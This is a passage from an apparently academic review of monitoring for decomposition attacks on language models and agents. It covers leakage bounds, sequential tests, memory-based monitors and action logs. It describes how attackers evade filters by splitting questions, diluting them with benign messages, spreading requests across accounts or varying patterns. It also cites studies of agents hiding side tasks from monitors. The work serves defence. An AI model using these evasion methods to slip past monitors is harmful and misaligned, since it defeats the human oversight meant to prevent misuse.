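Decomposition leaked more and raised fewer flags in every comparison, although the difference in leakage for Mistral-7B on chemistry could be chance. The flag counts also put an upper limit on how many attacks a stateless filter could have caught. Mistral-7B's biology attacks raised 0.34 flags on average, so at most 34% of them raised any flag. Even a defender who acted on a single flag would have missed at least 66% of these attacks and at least 97% of Llama-8B's, though the filter would have flagged every one of these questions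 if it had been asked outright.

For the conference version, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) added more filters, target models and questions, and again found that decomposition leaked more and raised fewer flags. They report that it failed when subquestions left out context the target model needed, or when the forbidden question asked for a single fact that couldn't be split.

Leakage measures what the attacker learns from the model's answers, not what the defender learns about the user. A poisoner who asks the same question about painkillers as a nurse learns the dose without revealing anything about who is asking. A user who openly asks for a forbidden cake recipe and is refused reveals their intent but learns nothing. Leakage also differs from ordinary mutual information because it counts only movement towards harmful answers. An attacker who becomes certain of a harmless wrong answer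 has gained information in the ordinary sense, but that gain doesn't count as leakage.

Because leakage doesn't depend on who is asking, a defender can limit it without inferring intent. Glukhov and colleagues define a censorship mechanism that keeps the expected leakage of any single answer below a bound ε, even for the worst-case attacker. Over k answers, the total leakage is at most kε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes.

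Glukhov and colleagues also give a simple mechanism that meets the bound. It returns the real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest expected leakage from one answer. Suppose one answer could leak 2 bits and the defender will tolerate 0.6 bits over six independent answers. Then ε is 0.1 and t is 0.05, so every user of the affected part of the service, including the nurse, gets a real answer one time in twenty.

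Other mechanisms could waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on all of them. A benign user can learn much only if the knowledge they want differs from what attackers want, or if the answers also make attackers more confident of something harmless. The first condition fails, for example, when a nurse and a poisoner want the same dosage figure for a painkiller.

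## Can a monitor recover the signal by remembering more?

A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier messages, so several signs that are too weak to act on individually may be strong enough together. How much this helps depends on how well the monitor can link related messages.

### Adding up weak evidence

Under Bayes' rule each sign multiplies the odds of misuse, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the multiplier is called the log-likelihood ratio, and a monitor can keep a running total of it:

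total = the sum over all messages of ln(p(sign | harmful) / p(sign | benign)).

The sum is valid only if the signs are independent once intent is known.

Suppose a classifier flags 30% of harmful messages and 1% of benign ones. A flag adds ln(0.30/0.01), or 3.40, to the total, and a message without a flag adds ln(0.70/0.99), or −0.35. A harmful message therefore adds 0.3 × 3.40 − 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.78 on average. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. One nat is 1.44 bits, so 0.78 nats is about 1.1 bits, the amount calculated earlier for one disguised case of misuse.

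Five harmful messages give 3.9 nats on average, enough to multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by about 49. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, that raises the probability from 0.1% to 4.7%. But the total depends heavily on chance. About one attacker in six would raise no flag in five messages, and would look more innocent than a user who had sent nothing.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, turns the running total into a decision. The defender picks a tolerable false-alarm rate α and miss rate β. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), clears the user when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise waits for the next message. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the thresholds are 4.50 and −2.29. Two flags among the first eight messages then trigger an alarm, and seven unflagged messages at the start clear the user. For independent messages that all come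 from the same source, no test with the same error rates needs fewer messages on average.

An attacker's messages don't all have to come from the same source. An attacker who opened with seven harmless questions would have a 93% chance of being cleared before asking anything harmful. A service therefore needs a test that never clears anyone permanently. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, meets this need by resetting its running total to zero whenever it would go negative.

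*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which a user gradually steers a model towards harmful answers. A small network reads the model's internal activations at each turn and produces a risk score. SafeDream converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations and adds the result to a running total. When the total is high but still below the threshold, a second network simulates how the conversation might continue with hostile and with harmless messages. SafeDream raises an alarm early if the two simulated continuations differ enough.

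On three benchmarks, SafeDream's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.92, while five guard models that judged each turn alone scored between 0.65 and 0.82. SafeDream raised the alarm about one turn before the model complied, with false-positive rates of 7% to 8%, whereas the guard models on average raised it afterward. Memory probably explains only part of the gap, because three methods that retrain the model itself scored between 0.82 and 0.90, and they typically judge turns separately too. The design may suit short conversations better than long ones, because it subtracts only the benign average, and the remaining random variation can slowly build up to a false alarm.

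### How harmless messages dilute the evidence

In the running example, about ten unflagged messages cancel one flag in a CUSUM total, because each subtracts 0.35. An attacker can exploit this by asking about other things in between. Suppose the five harmful messages arrive among 95 benign ones, and the monitor looks only at the overall flag rate. It should expect 1.5 flags from the harmful messages and 0.95 from the others, a rate of 2.45% against 1% for an ordinary user. The expected evidence is

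100 × [0.0245 × ln(0.0245/0.01) + 0.9755 × ln(0.9755/0.99)] = 0.76 nats.

The harmful messages haven't changed, but four fifths of the evidence has gone.

| Harmful messages | Benign messages | Expected evidence, in nats | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.9 | 49 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 995 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

A cruder rule, which reports any user with at least one flagged message, has a different problem: it wrongly reports more benign users as people send more messages. Suppose each attacker sends five harmful messages. If everyone sends five messages in total, the rule catches 83% of attackers and wrongly reports 5% of benign users. If everyone sends 100, it catches 94% of attackers but wrongly reports 63% of benign users.

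*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests this kind of rule, in which one flagged turn is enough to flag the conversation. A detector called JDPI wrongly flagged 51% of benign conversations when it scored each message alone, but 22% when it scored the user's accumulated messages. Its miss rate also fell, from 6.3% to 4.2%. With the history, a flag multiplied the odds that a conversation was an attack by 4.4 instead of 1.8. Another classifier in the same test flagged every conversation with or without the history.

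Dilution works because a count of flags doesn't show which messages belong together. If the monitor could tell that five of the 100 messages concerned the same task, it could judge those five separately and recover the 3.9 nats. To do that, it has to remember what the messages were about.

### What a monitor has to remember

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) work out what such a memory must contain. They model decomposition within one interaction, which they call a mosaic attack, as a game of N turns. The attacker knows the intent and chooses the prompts. At each turn the defender answers or refuses, using whatever part of the history it can observe.

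The argument starts from an "ambiguous fragment", a prompt that is helpful to answer after one history but completes a harmful task after another. For example, the question about oven temperature is harmless after questions about drying herbs but completes the forbidden recipe after questions about batter. A stateless defender receives the same words in both cases, so it must answer with the same probability p. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least p. To prevent every failure, the defender must set p to zero, and then the person drying herbs never gets an answer.

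Reading the last ten or hundred prompts isn't enough to recover the signal in general. La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations that differ only in their first prompt, which makes an answer at the last turn harmful in one but not in the other. At that turn, any window shorter than the whole conversation contains the same prompts in both, so the defender has to treat them alike. The proof restricts the window to the user's prompts because a defender that could also reread its own replies could use them to store information about earlier prompts. A window may still catch many real attacks, but the theorem shows that for any fixed length there is some attack the defender can't handle without refusing honest users.

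A "watchman", a compact state that the defender updates after every message, does suffice. The state must distinguish histories where answering now could lead to harm, even if the defender refused everything afterwards, from histories where it could not. The defender refuses in the first case and answers in the second. This prevents every failure because the defender answers its last message only if no harm can follow once it refuses everything afterwards, and it does refuse everything after that message.

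The guarantee assumes that refusing throughout never causes harm, and that benign users whose histories lead to the same state can use the same answer. Its most demanding assumption is that answering is safe in every history where a benign user needs an answer. This fails if a nurse and a poisoner send the same sequence of questions, because a monitor cannot tell identical histories apart, however much it remembers.

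### How expensive the memory is

If a harmful task has m fragments, an exact monitor may need 2^m states, one for each subset of fragments that could have appeared, because the same next few messages could complete the task from one subset but not from another. Twenty fragments require about a million states. However, storing the current state takes only m bits, or 20 in this case, because the monitor can use one bit per fragment to record whether that fragment has appeared.

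Deciding whether the remembered fragments combine into something harmful can be harder. La Malfa and colleagues consider a monitor that holds N remembered items and can ask an oracle only whether a particular subset of them, together with the new prompt, completes something harmful. If harm has no pattern, any subset the monitor hasn't tried could be the harmful one, so an exact answer can take 2^N questions, or about a billion for 30 items. A randomised method that is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs at least a third as many.

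The bound disappears if harm is monotone, meaning that adding items to a harmful set never makes it harmless. One question about the full set is then enough to determine whether any part of it is harmful. Most real misuse is probably close to monotone, because someone who knows how to cause harm can still do so after learning something unrelated. But a real monitor, unlike an oracle, may fail to notice five relevant items in a list of a hundred.

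For imperfect monitors, La Malfa and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful outcome over N turns is at most N times the false-negative rate, because every harmful outcome involves at least one unsafe message that the monitor passed as safe. Guaranteeing less than a 1% chance of a harmful outcome over 100 turns requires a false-negative rate below 0.01%. At a rate of 1%, the bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

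The false-negative rate in this bound is the rate on the worst possible history, which a benchmark average can't establish. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of a monitor that labels everything safe. It is almost always right on a test set in which unsafe histories are rare, but it fails every time against an attacker who chooses an unsafe history.

False positives don't build up the way misses do. If helpfulness simply adds up across turns, a monitor that wrongly refuses at most 5% of useful requests keeps at least 95% of the exact watchman's helpfulness, however long the conversation. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that long conversations may justify accepting more false positives to reduce misses. Their conclusion holds for a service that refuses single messages. But if a service suspends an account after one flag, a 1% false-positive rate per message would suspend 63% of benign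 users within 100 messages, as described earlier.

### Training defenders against adapting attackers

La Malfa and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders against each other. They gave each of three open models two small sets of trainable weights, one for attacking and one for defending, and a judge model scored each conversation. Training made the attackers stronger. On tasks held out from training, the Qwen attacker's success rate against an untrained defender rose from 17% to 29%, and the Gemma attacker's rose from 63% to 74%. The table shows how training affected the defenders' performance against untrained attackers. WildMosaic is the dataset built for the study, and the other two are public.

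| Defender | Test set | Attacks that succeed | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | WildMosaic | 17.0% → 7.7% | 0% → 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AdvBench | 22.4% → 7.1% | 1.9% → 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | WildJailbreak | 15.4% → 7.3% | 1.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemma4-26B | WildMosaic | 63.0% → 48.5% | 0% → 5.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | AdvBench | 69.9% → 52.5% | 0% → 5.5% |
| Gemma4-26B | WildJailbreak | 42.1% → 36.2% | 0.1% → 10.6% |
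| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | WildMosaic | 7.5% → 4.6% | 0% → 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | AdvBench | 6.0% → 2.2% | 21.7% → 22.0% |

Qwen's result on WildMosaic is the best in the table, since attack success more than halved and refusals hardly changed. Gemma's result on WildJailbreak looks more like a shift in the threshold. After training, it stopped about 6 more attacks in every 100 but refused 10.5 more benign requests in every 100. If one request in 1,000 were misuse and honest users were refused at the same rates, the defender would refuse nearly 1,800 more benign requests for each extra attack it stopped.

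These results support training against adaptive attackers, but they don't test whether remembering more helps a monitor, because they compare trained and untrained defenders rather than defenders with and without memory.

### Keeping the most suspicious messages

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what memory adds. Its pipeline, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, uses a language model to rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. It keeps only the rewritten questions that a safety-trained model refuses, a weak model gets wrong, and strong models willing to answer agree on. About 1% passed every filter, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity.

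The attacker was a weak model that split each question, sent the parts to a strong model and combined the answers. GPT-5 gave the correct answer to 1% of the biology questions when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 19%, and the best version of this decomposition raised it to 51%. On several models that refused less often, jailbreaks did as well as decomposition or better.

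To measure detection, Brown and colleagues counted prompts derived from the refused questions as harmful, and prompts derived from the original test, which the strong models answer freely, as benign. This is a demanding comparison, because both kinds of prompt ask about the same hazardous subjects. These are the AUCs for Llama Guard 3 judging one prompt at a time:

| | Jailbreak prompts | Parts of split questions |
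|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on examples of the attack | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training helped with both, but the trained filter still ranked a harmful part below a benign one about a quarter of the time. The defender also had an advantage because it trained on a fifth of the prompts from the same attack it then faced.

Brown and colleagues then moved from judging messages to judging users. An obvious design gives the monitor each user's most recent messages, up to about 30. That worked when half of an attacker's messages were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless messages to push the harmful ones out of the window, much as the theorem about windows predicts. They instead used a buffer that keeps the 30 messages with the highest suspicion scores from the user's whole history, so a harmful message stays in memory until 30 others score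 higher. A language model reads the buffer and labels the user as harmful or benign.

The trained Llama Guard's AUC rose from 0.76 when it judged single messages to 0.79 when it judged users by thirty messages each. Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, did worse on single messages, with an AUC of 0.71, but better on users, with 0.86. This suggests that the gain comes from connecting the messages to each other, which a model trained to label single texts may not do well.

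The buffer still performs poorly under dilution. The next table shows how many of each monitor's flags are correct when both are set to catch 90% of harmful cases.

| Share of an attacker's messages that are harmful | Correct flags, single messages | Correct flags, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 1 in 4,000 | under 0.1% | 17% |

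Brown and colleagues take the steady right-hand column as a sign that the buffer copes with rare harmful messages, but at least four in five of its flags are wrong. The bottom row gives another reason for doubt. Users in the main experiment had between 10 and 400 past messages. If the same was true here, at least nine in ten of the harmful users in that row had not yet sent a harmful message. The monitor could then reach 90% only by flagging most users who had sent no harmful messages, and the 17% would mainly reflect how many harmful users the test contained.

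The buffer also depends on single-message scores, because it keeps only the messages that score as most suspicious. A biology student's 30 most suspicious questions out of 400 may look alarming too, and a well-disguised fragment of an attack may never score highly enough to be kept.

A less demanding option is to add up evidence within one conversation. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use a monitor that evaluates the accumulated dialogue instead of only the latest message. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, group this study with others that report success against split tasks. They point out that in all of these studies the monitor sees the entire history in which the attacker collects the answers.

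But more history is not always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task over a series of code changes. Monitors that simply received more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept track of the growing suspicion caught it.

### When no single account holds the evidence

All these methods assume that the messages come from one account. An attacker can instead open five accounts and send one harmful message from each. In the running example, each account then provides 0.78 nats on average, which roughly doubles the odds of misuse, and no account reaches 3.9. Pooling everyone's messages doesn't solve this. If the defender merges the five accounts with those of innocent people who sent 95 messages between them, the evidence is back to 0.76 nats, and the defender may also blame those people for the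 attacker's plan.

La Malfa and colleagues show that a team of coordinated attackers is no stronger than a single attacker. Their proof assumes that the defender sees the team's joint history, so the theory of the watchman doesn't cover this case.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tries to rebuild that joint history from the content of the messages. In the paper's attack, a weak open model acts as a supervisor that splits a hacking exercise into what look like ordinary engineering jobs and gives each to a GPT-5.2 agent that doesn't know the goal. The supervisor solved none of a set of hard exercises alone but 37% to 40% with the agents' help. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught tasks split within one conversation.

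The defence first scores every request for suspicion. It then converts the request into a vector that represents its meaning and places it in a cluster with similar requests from any account. When a cluster contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form one campaign. About 99% of requests skip this last step, so most users notice no delay.

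With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught between 81% and 87% of campaigns at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while a standard monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. At that rate, a monitor refuses about three benign conversations for every two harmful ones in the traffic, and real misuse is likely to be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

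Six testers with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters, so disguise can weaken grouping as well as scoring. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related clusters. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt even when they switch accounts. Flags became more frequent as related activity accumulated across sessions, while within a single conversation their frequency rose early and then levelled off.

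Clustering finds similar requests, but similarity doesn't establish that one person receives all the answers. Sun and colleagues distinguish a linkable group, which is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example through an account or payment details, from an access coalition, which is the person or group that collects the answers. If three new accounts ask about baking powder, oven temperatures and melting chocolate, they could belong to one person baking a cake or to three people with unrelated projects. The service's records are the same in both cases, so a monitor that relies only on them has to respond to both in the same way.

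By the data processing inequality, a better classifier or summary can't change this, because the service computes both from the same records. The defender's success then depends on the honest users who ask for the same things. Account age is a clue if they mostly write from established accounts and attackers from new ones, but not if honest users also arrive through new accounts. In that case, a service that blocks 1% of honest users' requests will also block about 1% of the attacker's, and a task in four parts will get through at the first attempt about 96% of the time. The attacker can also request any missing part again from another account. Sun and colleagues prove that with enough retries, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty against any monitor that has to keep false blocks low.

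They tested this on 91 tasks made up of 365 parts, and on 11,393 benign requests for the same parts. Defences had to block no more than 1% of those benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences stopped the attacks within these limits, including one that was given the exact part each request would supply. On types of task new to the defences, attackers collected every part on the first attempt at least 99% of the time, and by the second attempt every time. An attacker who adapted using only which requests the service allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed approach.

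Sun and colleagues limit their result to what a service can infer from requests and the account data attached to them. The result does not cover independent proof of identity or trustworthy records of what users or agents later did with the answers.

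## Do records of actions reveal more than words?

A service that runs an AI agent can log every tool call the agent makes, so it has some of the records that Sun and colleagues left out of their result.

Actions should be harder to disguise than requests, because an attacker eventually has to act on the harmful aim. Someone who wants to steal a company's records can describe the job as a story, an audit or several unrelated chores. But the theft succeeds only if the records reach the thief, and the step that sends them appears in the log.

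But one action can serve different aims. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that copies a folder of pictures, which could be a backup or the start of a theft. A log also covers only what happens inside the service. If a user has an agent draft a password-stealing email and then sends it from a private account, the log records only the draft. Pramod and colleagues point out that when several agents share a job, a coordinating agent can give each helper one harmless-looking piece, so that only the coordinator's log contains the whole plan. If the attacker runs the coordinator on a private machine, the service has no access to that log.

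### When a task becomes harmful

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests monitors on about 6,200 synthetic traces. Some contain harmful tasks that a user has split into parts, and others contain instructions planted in a tool's output. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's messages and made up most of the tool results. The benchmark compares 17 monitor configurations, 14 using prompted language models and three using guard models.

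Unlike most tests of monitors, this one measures when a trace is flagged as well as whether it is, since a flag is of little use after the data has been stolen. Each harmful trace has a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful in itself and ends with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In the trace with the password-stealing email, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag on the draft at message 14 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late. The interval score is the share of harmful traces in which the first flag falls inside the window.

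The table gives results for five of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4. For the interval scores, each monitor could flag at most 10% of benign traces. A dash means no threshold met that limit.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, split tasks | Interval score, split tasks | AUC, injections | Interval score, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The action | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
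| The whole conversation | The aim of the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.52 | – |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.985 | 0.95 |
| Quotes picked from the conversation | How suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| User messages and tool results only | The chance of a harmful aim | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.51 | – |

On split tasks, the AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, but even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting the fraudulent email or looking for a target's passwords. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label came too late, and one was a plain mistake.

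The benchmark counts those early flags as errors because it treats preparation as harmless. But a flag on the draft may be useful to a defender who wants to know what the user is trying to achieve. The interval score therefore measures whether a monitor flags the right time to interrupt an agent, which is narrower than measuring whether it detects the user's aim.

The scores are also somewhat inflated, because they use whichever threshold worked best on the test traces. When Pramod and colleagues fixed the thresholds beforehand, the best interval score on split tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.38, and the score of the monitor that judges the tasks together fell from 0.17 to 0.04.

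At the 10% limit on false positives, the monitor that reads the whole conversation and judges the latest action catches 94% of harmful split tasks. That limit is loose for a live service, but the monitors mostly could not meet stricter ones. Pairing each monitor in the first three rows with each of the two kinds of attack gives six combinations, and only one had a threshold that kept false positives to 2%. In the other five, the monitor gave too many benign traces the highest possible score.

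### Judging the action or the request

On split tasks, monitors perform about as well when they judge the tasks as when they judge the agent's actions. The monitor in the last row isn't given the agent's messages, yet its AUC is within 0.01 of the AUC for the monitor that judges the latest action. The user's requests and the tool results contain most of the information the monitors can use.

Judging the action raises the AUC on injected instructions from 0.52 to 0.985 because of how the test works. Every trace in this part of the benchmark contains a planted instruction, including the benign ones, in which the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. Only the agent's behaviour distinguishes the two classes, so a monitor has to judge that behaviour. The monitor that judges the tasks together gave its highest score to 63% of the benign traces, because it reacted to the planted text whether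 or not the agent obeyed.

The comparison is fair for a defender who wants to stop harmful actions, since agents often read hostile text and correctly ignore it. It is less useful for inferring a user's intent, because the user never asked for the planted task. To find out who wanted the harm, the defender has to check the words to see whether the instruction came from the user or from an email.

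### Requests that the agent refuses

A second set of controls separates the request from the action on split tasks. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful traces up to a chosen point and then had the agent refuse to continue. When the agent refuses at the first harmful step, the copy contains the same requests as the original up to that point but no harmful actions.

| Monitor | AUC against ordinary benign traces | AUC against refused copies | Refused copies flagged |
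|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.59 | 95% |
| Judges the latest action | 0.95 | 0.83 | 47% |

The monitor that judges the tasks together treats a refusal as further evidence of harm. It gave the refusal messages an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10, presumably because a message that declines to help with fraud confirms that the conversation is about fraud. The monitor that judges actions scored the same messages 1 out of 10. In the refused copies, it flagged only earlier, preparatory steps.

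Pramod and colleagues count every flag on these copies as a false positive, because the agent was about to refuse and the flag takes reviewers' time away from real attacks. They also accept that a harmful request is grounds for suspicion. For a defender trying to infer intent, the request is decisive, because a user who asks for a fraud and gets refused had the same aim as one who gets help. The drop from 0.96 to 0.59 therefore shows that this monitor responds to what the user wants and hardly at all to what the agent does. This is a flaw if the monitor is used to interrupt agents, but it may be what a defender needs when reviewing accounts.

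### Rewriting the record

Pramod and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark "does not say anything about the robustness to an intentional adversary". But they ran a small trial in which a language model tried to disguise traces that a monitor had caught. On split tasks, the model could rewrite the agent's commentary but not the tool calls. On injections, it could also reword the planted instruction. The model had five attempts at each trace and learned after each attempt why the monitor had flagged the trace.

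The disguises rarely worked. Against the monitor that judges the tasks together, 5 of 40 injection traces and 2 of 40 split tasks got through. Against the monitor that judges actions, with its threshold set to flag 10% of benign traces, no injection traces and 1 split task got through. This supports the idea that rewording does little to hide a fixed action.

Real attackers, however, can choose different actions, which makes them much stronger than attackers who can only describe the same actions differently. Pramod and colleagues contrast their trial with two studies in which the agent was the adversary and planned its steps to fit a cover story. In SLEIGHT-Bench (2026), a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten tries at each, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the experiment by Hills and colleagues, where the agent spread a side task over code changes, at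 least 65% of attacks escaped detection.

### Why the scores are higher than for single prompts

Differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap between an AUC of 0.96 and the 0.60 that Llama Guard 3 achieved on parts of split questions in the study by Brown and colleagues.

- **Data.** The parts of split questions read like ordinary biology, while some requests in the newer benchmark are far less innocent. In the trace with the password-stealing email, the user finally asks the agent to send the findings to an address that contains the words "finance hacker".
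- **Controls.** The benign traces for split tasks are ordinary multi-step jobs, which are easier to tell from a fraud than the older test's benign questions on hazardous subjects were from its harmful ones.
- **View.** The older filter judged one prompt. The newer monitors judge a trace of about 30 messages and keep the highest score, so a single revealing step is enough. This applies even to the monitor that reads one message at a time.

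A better monitor may explain some of the gap, but Llama Guard 4, a newer guard model, also reached 0.91 on the main set of split tasks without special prompting. Changing only the controls can also greatly change one monitor's AUC, as the score of 0.59 against refused copies shows.

Synthetic data is another possible explanation. Gemma 4 was shown the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's steps, so it may have left clues that a real agent would not. When Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful traces without showing it the goal, the AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. Showing the model the goal is therefore unlikely to be the explanation, though the invented tool results could contain other clues.

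### Agents that use a computer

Tian and colleagues tested monitors on agents that operated a computer inside an isolated system. They gave nine language models 52 harmful computer tasks, such as switching off a firewall, and 52 plain malicious prompts, such as a request for instructions to make a drug. Automatic checks of the computer's final state determined whether each agent had succeeded. The most compliant model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 90% of the computer tasks.

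Four other language model set-ups then served as monitors. The table gives the share of harmful cases each one flagged, averaged over the nine agents.

| Monitor | Plain malicious prompts | Computer tasks | Computer tasks, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 72% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 81% | 69% |

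All four monitors did worse on the computer tasks. Tian and colleagues suggest that a plain prompt produces a single answer that is easy to interpret, while a computer task produces a series of small steps that are each ambiguous. The subject matter probably also contributes. One task is to find a company's revenue document and change the figure to $5 million, which an accountant would also do to correct a mistake.

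In the first two columns, the monitor read the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as the commands. In the last column it read only the commands, and every monitor caught fewer cases. The comparison is not exact, because the last column also excludes tasks that the agent refused at once, but here the words revealed more than the actions did. In the example of the copied pictures, the instruction described the transfer as stealthy and unauthorised. Without it, the monitor had only the commands to create a folder and copy files into it, and judged them harmless. A real attacker would be unlikely to state the aim so plainly, so the last column may be closer to what a defender would face.

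Including an agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When one agent overloaded a computer's processor and then shut the machine down, a monitor given only the commands flagged it, but a monitor also given the reasoning classified it as a routine stress test.

These rates don't show how informative a flag is, because Tian and colleagues gave the monitors no benign tasks. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The study included harmless versions of the computer tasks, with the same structure and difficulty, that could have served as controls. Tian and colleagues used them only to check whether one agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been failing the harmful tasks because it refused to do them.

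### What a fixed list of patterns can catch

A cheaper monitor for actions needs no language model. It holds a list of rules, each of which flags an agent that takes one action and then a forbidden one within a few steps, such as looking up an account and then transferring money out of it. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, proves a limit on such lists. If p₁ is the share of attacks that follow the commonest pattern, p₂ the share that follow the next commonest, and so on, then a monitor with n rules satisfies

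share of attacks caught ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Each rule detects one pattern, so n rules detect at most n patterns. Each attack follows only one pattern, so the share of attacks caught is the sum of the shares that follow each detected pattern. That sum is largest when the rules cover the n most common patterns.

Suppose attacks on a bank's agent follow 23 patterns. One accounts for half of all attacks, another for 20%, a third for 10%, and each of the other twenty for 1%. If each rule covers one pattern, three rules can catch at most 80% of attacks, and each further rule adds at most one percentage point. If attacks were spread evenly across the patterns, three rules could catch at most about 13%. Attackers have to carry out the theft, but they can vary how they do it, which can make a small set of rules less effective.

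The bound depends on three assumptions:

- **One pattern per rule.** A broader rule, such as one that flags any payment to an account the customer has never used, could catch many patterns at once. It would probably also flag more honest payments, so false alarms are what really limit how broad a rule can be.
- **One pattern per attack.** If an attack contains two patterns but the count assigns it to only one, a rule for the other pattern still catches it, and the monitor can exceed the bound.
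- **A fixed list.** A defender who keeps replacing rules as attacks change can catch more over time than any single list allows.

Zhang also relates the bound to the entropy of the attack patterns. Spread-out attacks do have higher entropy, but the relation Zhang states is wrong in general. According to one corollary, a single rule can catch at most half of all attacks once the entropy reaches one bit. But if one pattern makes up 90% of attacks and a hundred others make up 0.1% each, the entropy is 1.13 bits and one rule still catches 90%. A long list of rare patterns raises the entropy without making the common one harder to catch. The sum of the top n shares is therefore a more reliable guide than entropy.

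The experiments support the general idea more than the exact bound. Zhang derived eight rules from attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, then applied them to agents running eight models. The rules caught 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek model but 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the eight models, higher entropy was associated with lower detection (a correlation of −0.87).

However, the method can't confirm the bound, because Zhang took the patterns only from attacks the monitor missed, while the bound concerns all attacks. The figures for Gemini also conflict. The paper reports that eight rules could catch at most 27%, but the seven largest groups it lists contain 54 of the 135 missed attacks (40%).

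New rules derived from Gemini's own attacks did not improve detection. Zhang attributes this to the bound, but detection stayed at 6%, well below the bound of 27%, so something else must have limited the rules. One possible cause is false alarms. Two of the original eight rules were switched off because they flagged more than 5% of benign tasks.

The attacks in this study were injected instructions, and they varied because each model carried them out differently. A person who knew the rules would also have reason to vary the pattern deliberately.

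### Recognising the tools but not the aim

Records of actions can reveal a lot about the software behind an attack, which is a separate question from the attacker's intent. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) use these records to identify the language model and the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. The observer is the owner of the system under attack, who sees only the requests and commands that arrive.

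Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords, in exchange for behaviour that reveals something about the attacker. Some ask a client to name its model as a normal part of connecting. Others require a written justification, which reveals the model's style. To identify the harness, one decoy delays its answer for 150 seconds and records when the caller gives up, because different harnesses have different time limits.

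Using both the declared name and writing style, the method identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. In a separate test, it identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. When agents were instructed to give a false name, accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%, but accuracy based on style fell only from 81% to 77%. Lying about the name left other evidence in place, as did rewriting the commentary on a fixed action.

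The agents had seven different attack tasks, from finding weaknesses to stealing data. When Pasquini and colleagues left one task out of the training data and tested on it, the combined accuracy stayed within one percentage point. The method is dependable because the fingerprint stays the same whatever the attacker is trying to do, but this also makes it a poor guide to intent, since a sign of intent has to change with the attacker's aim.

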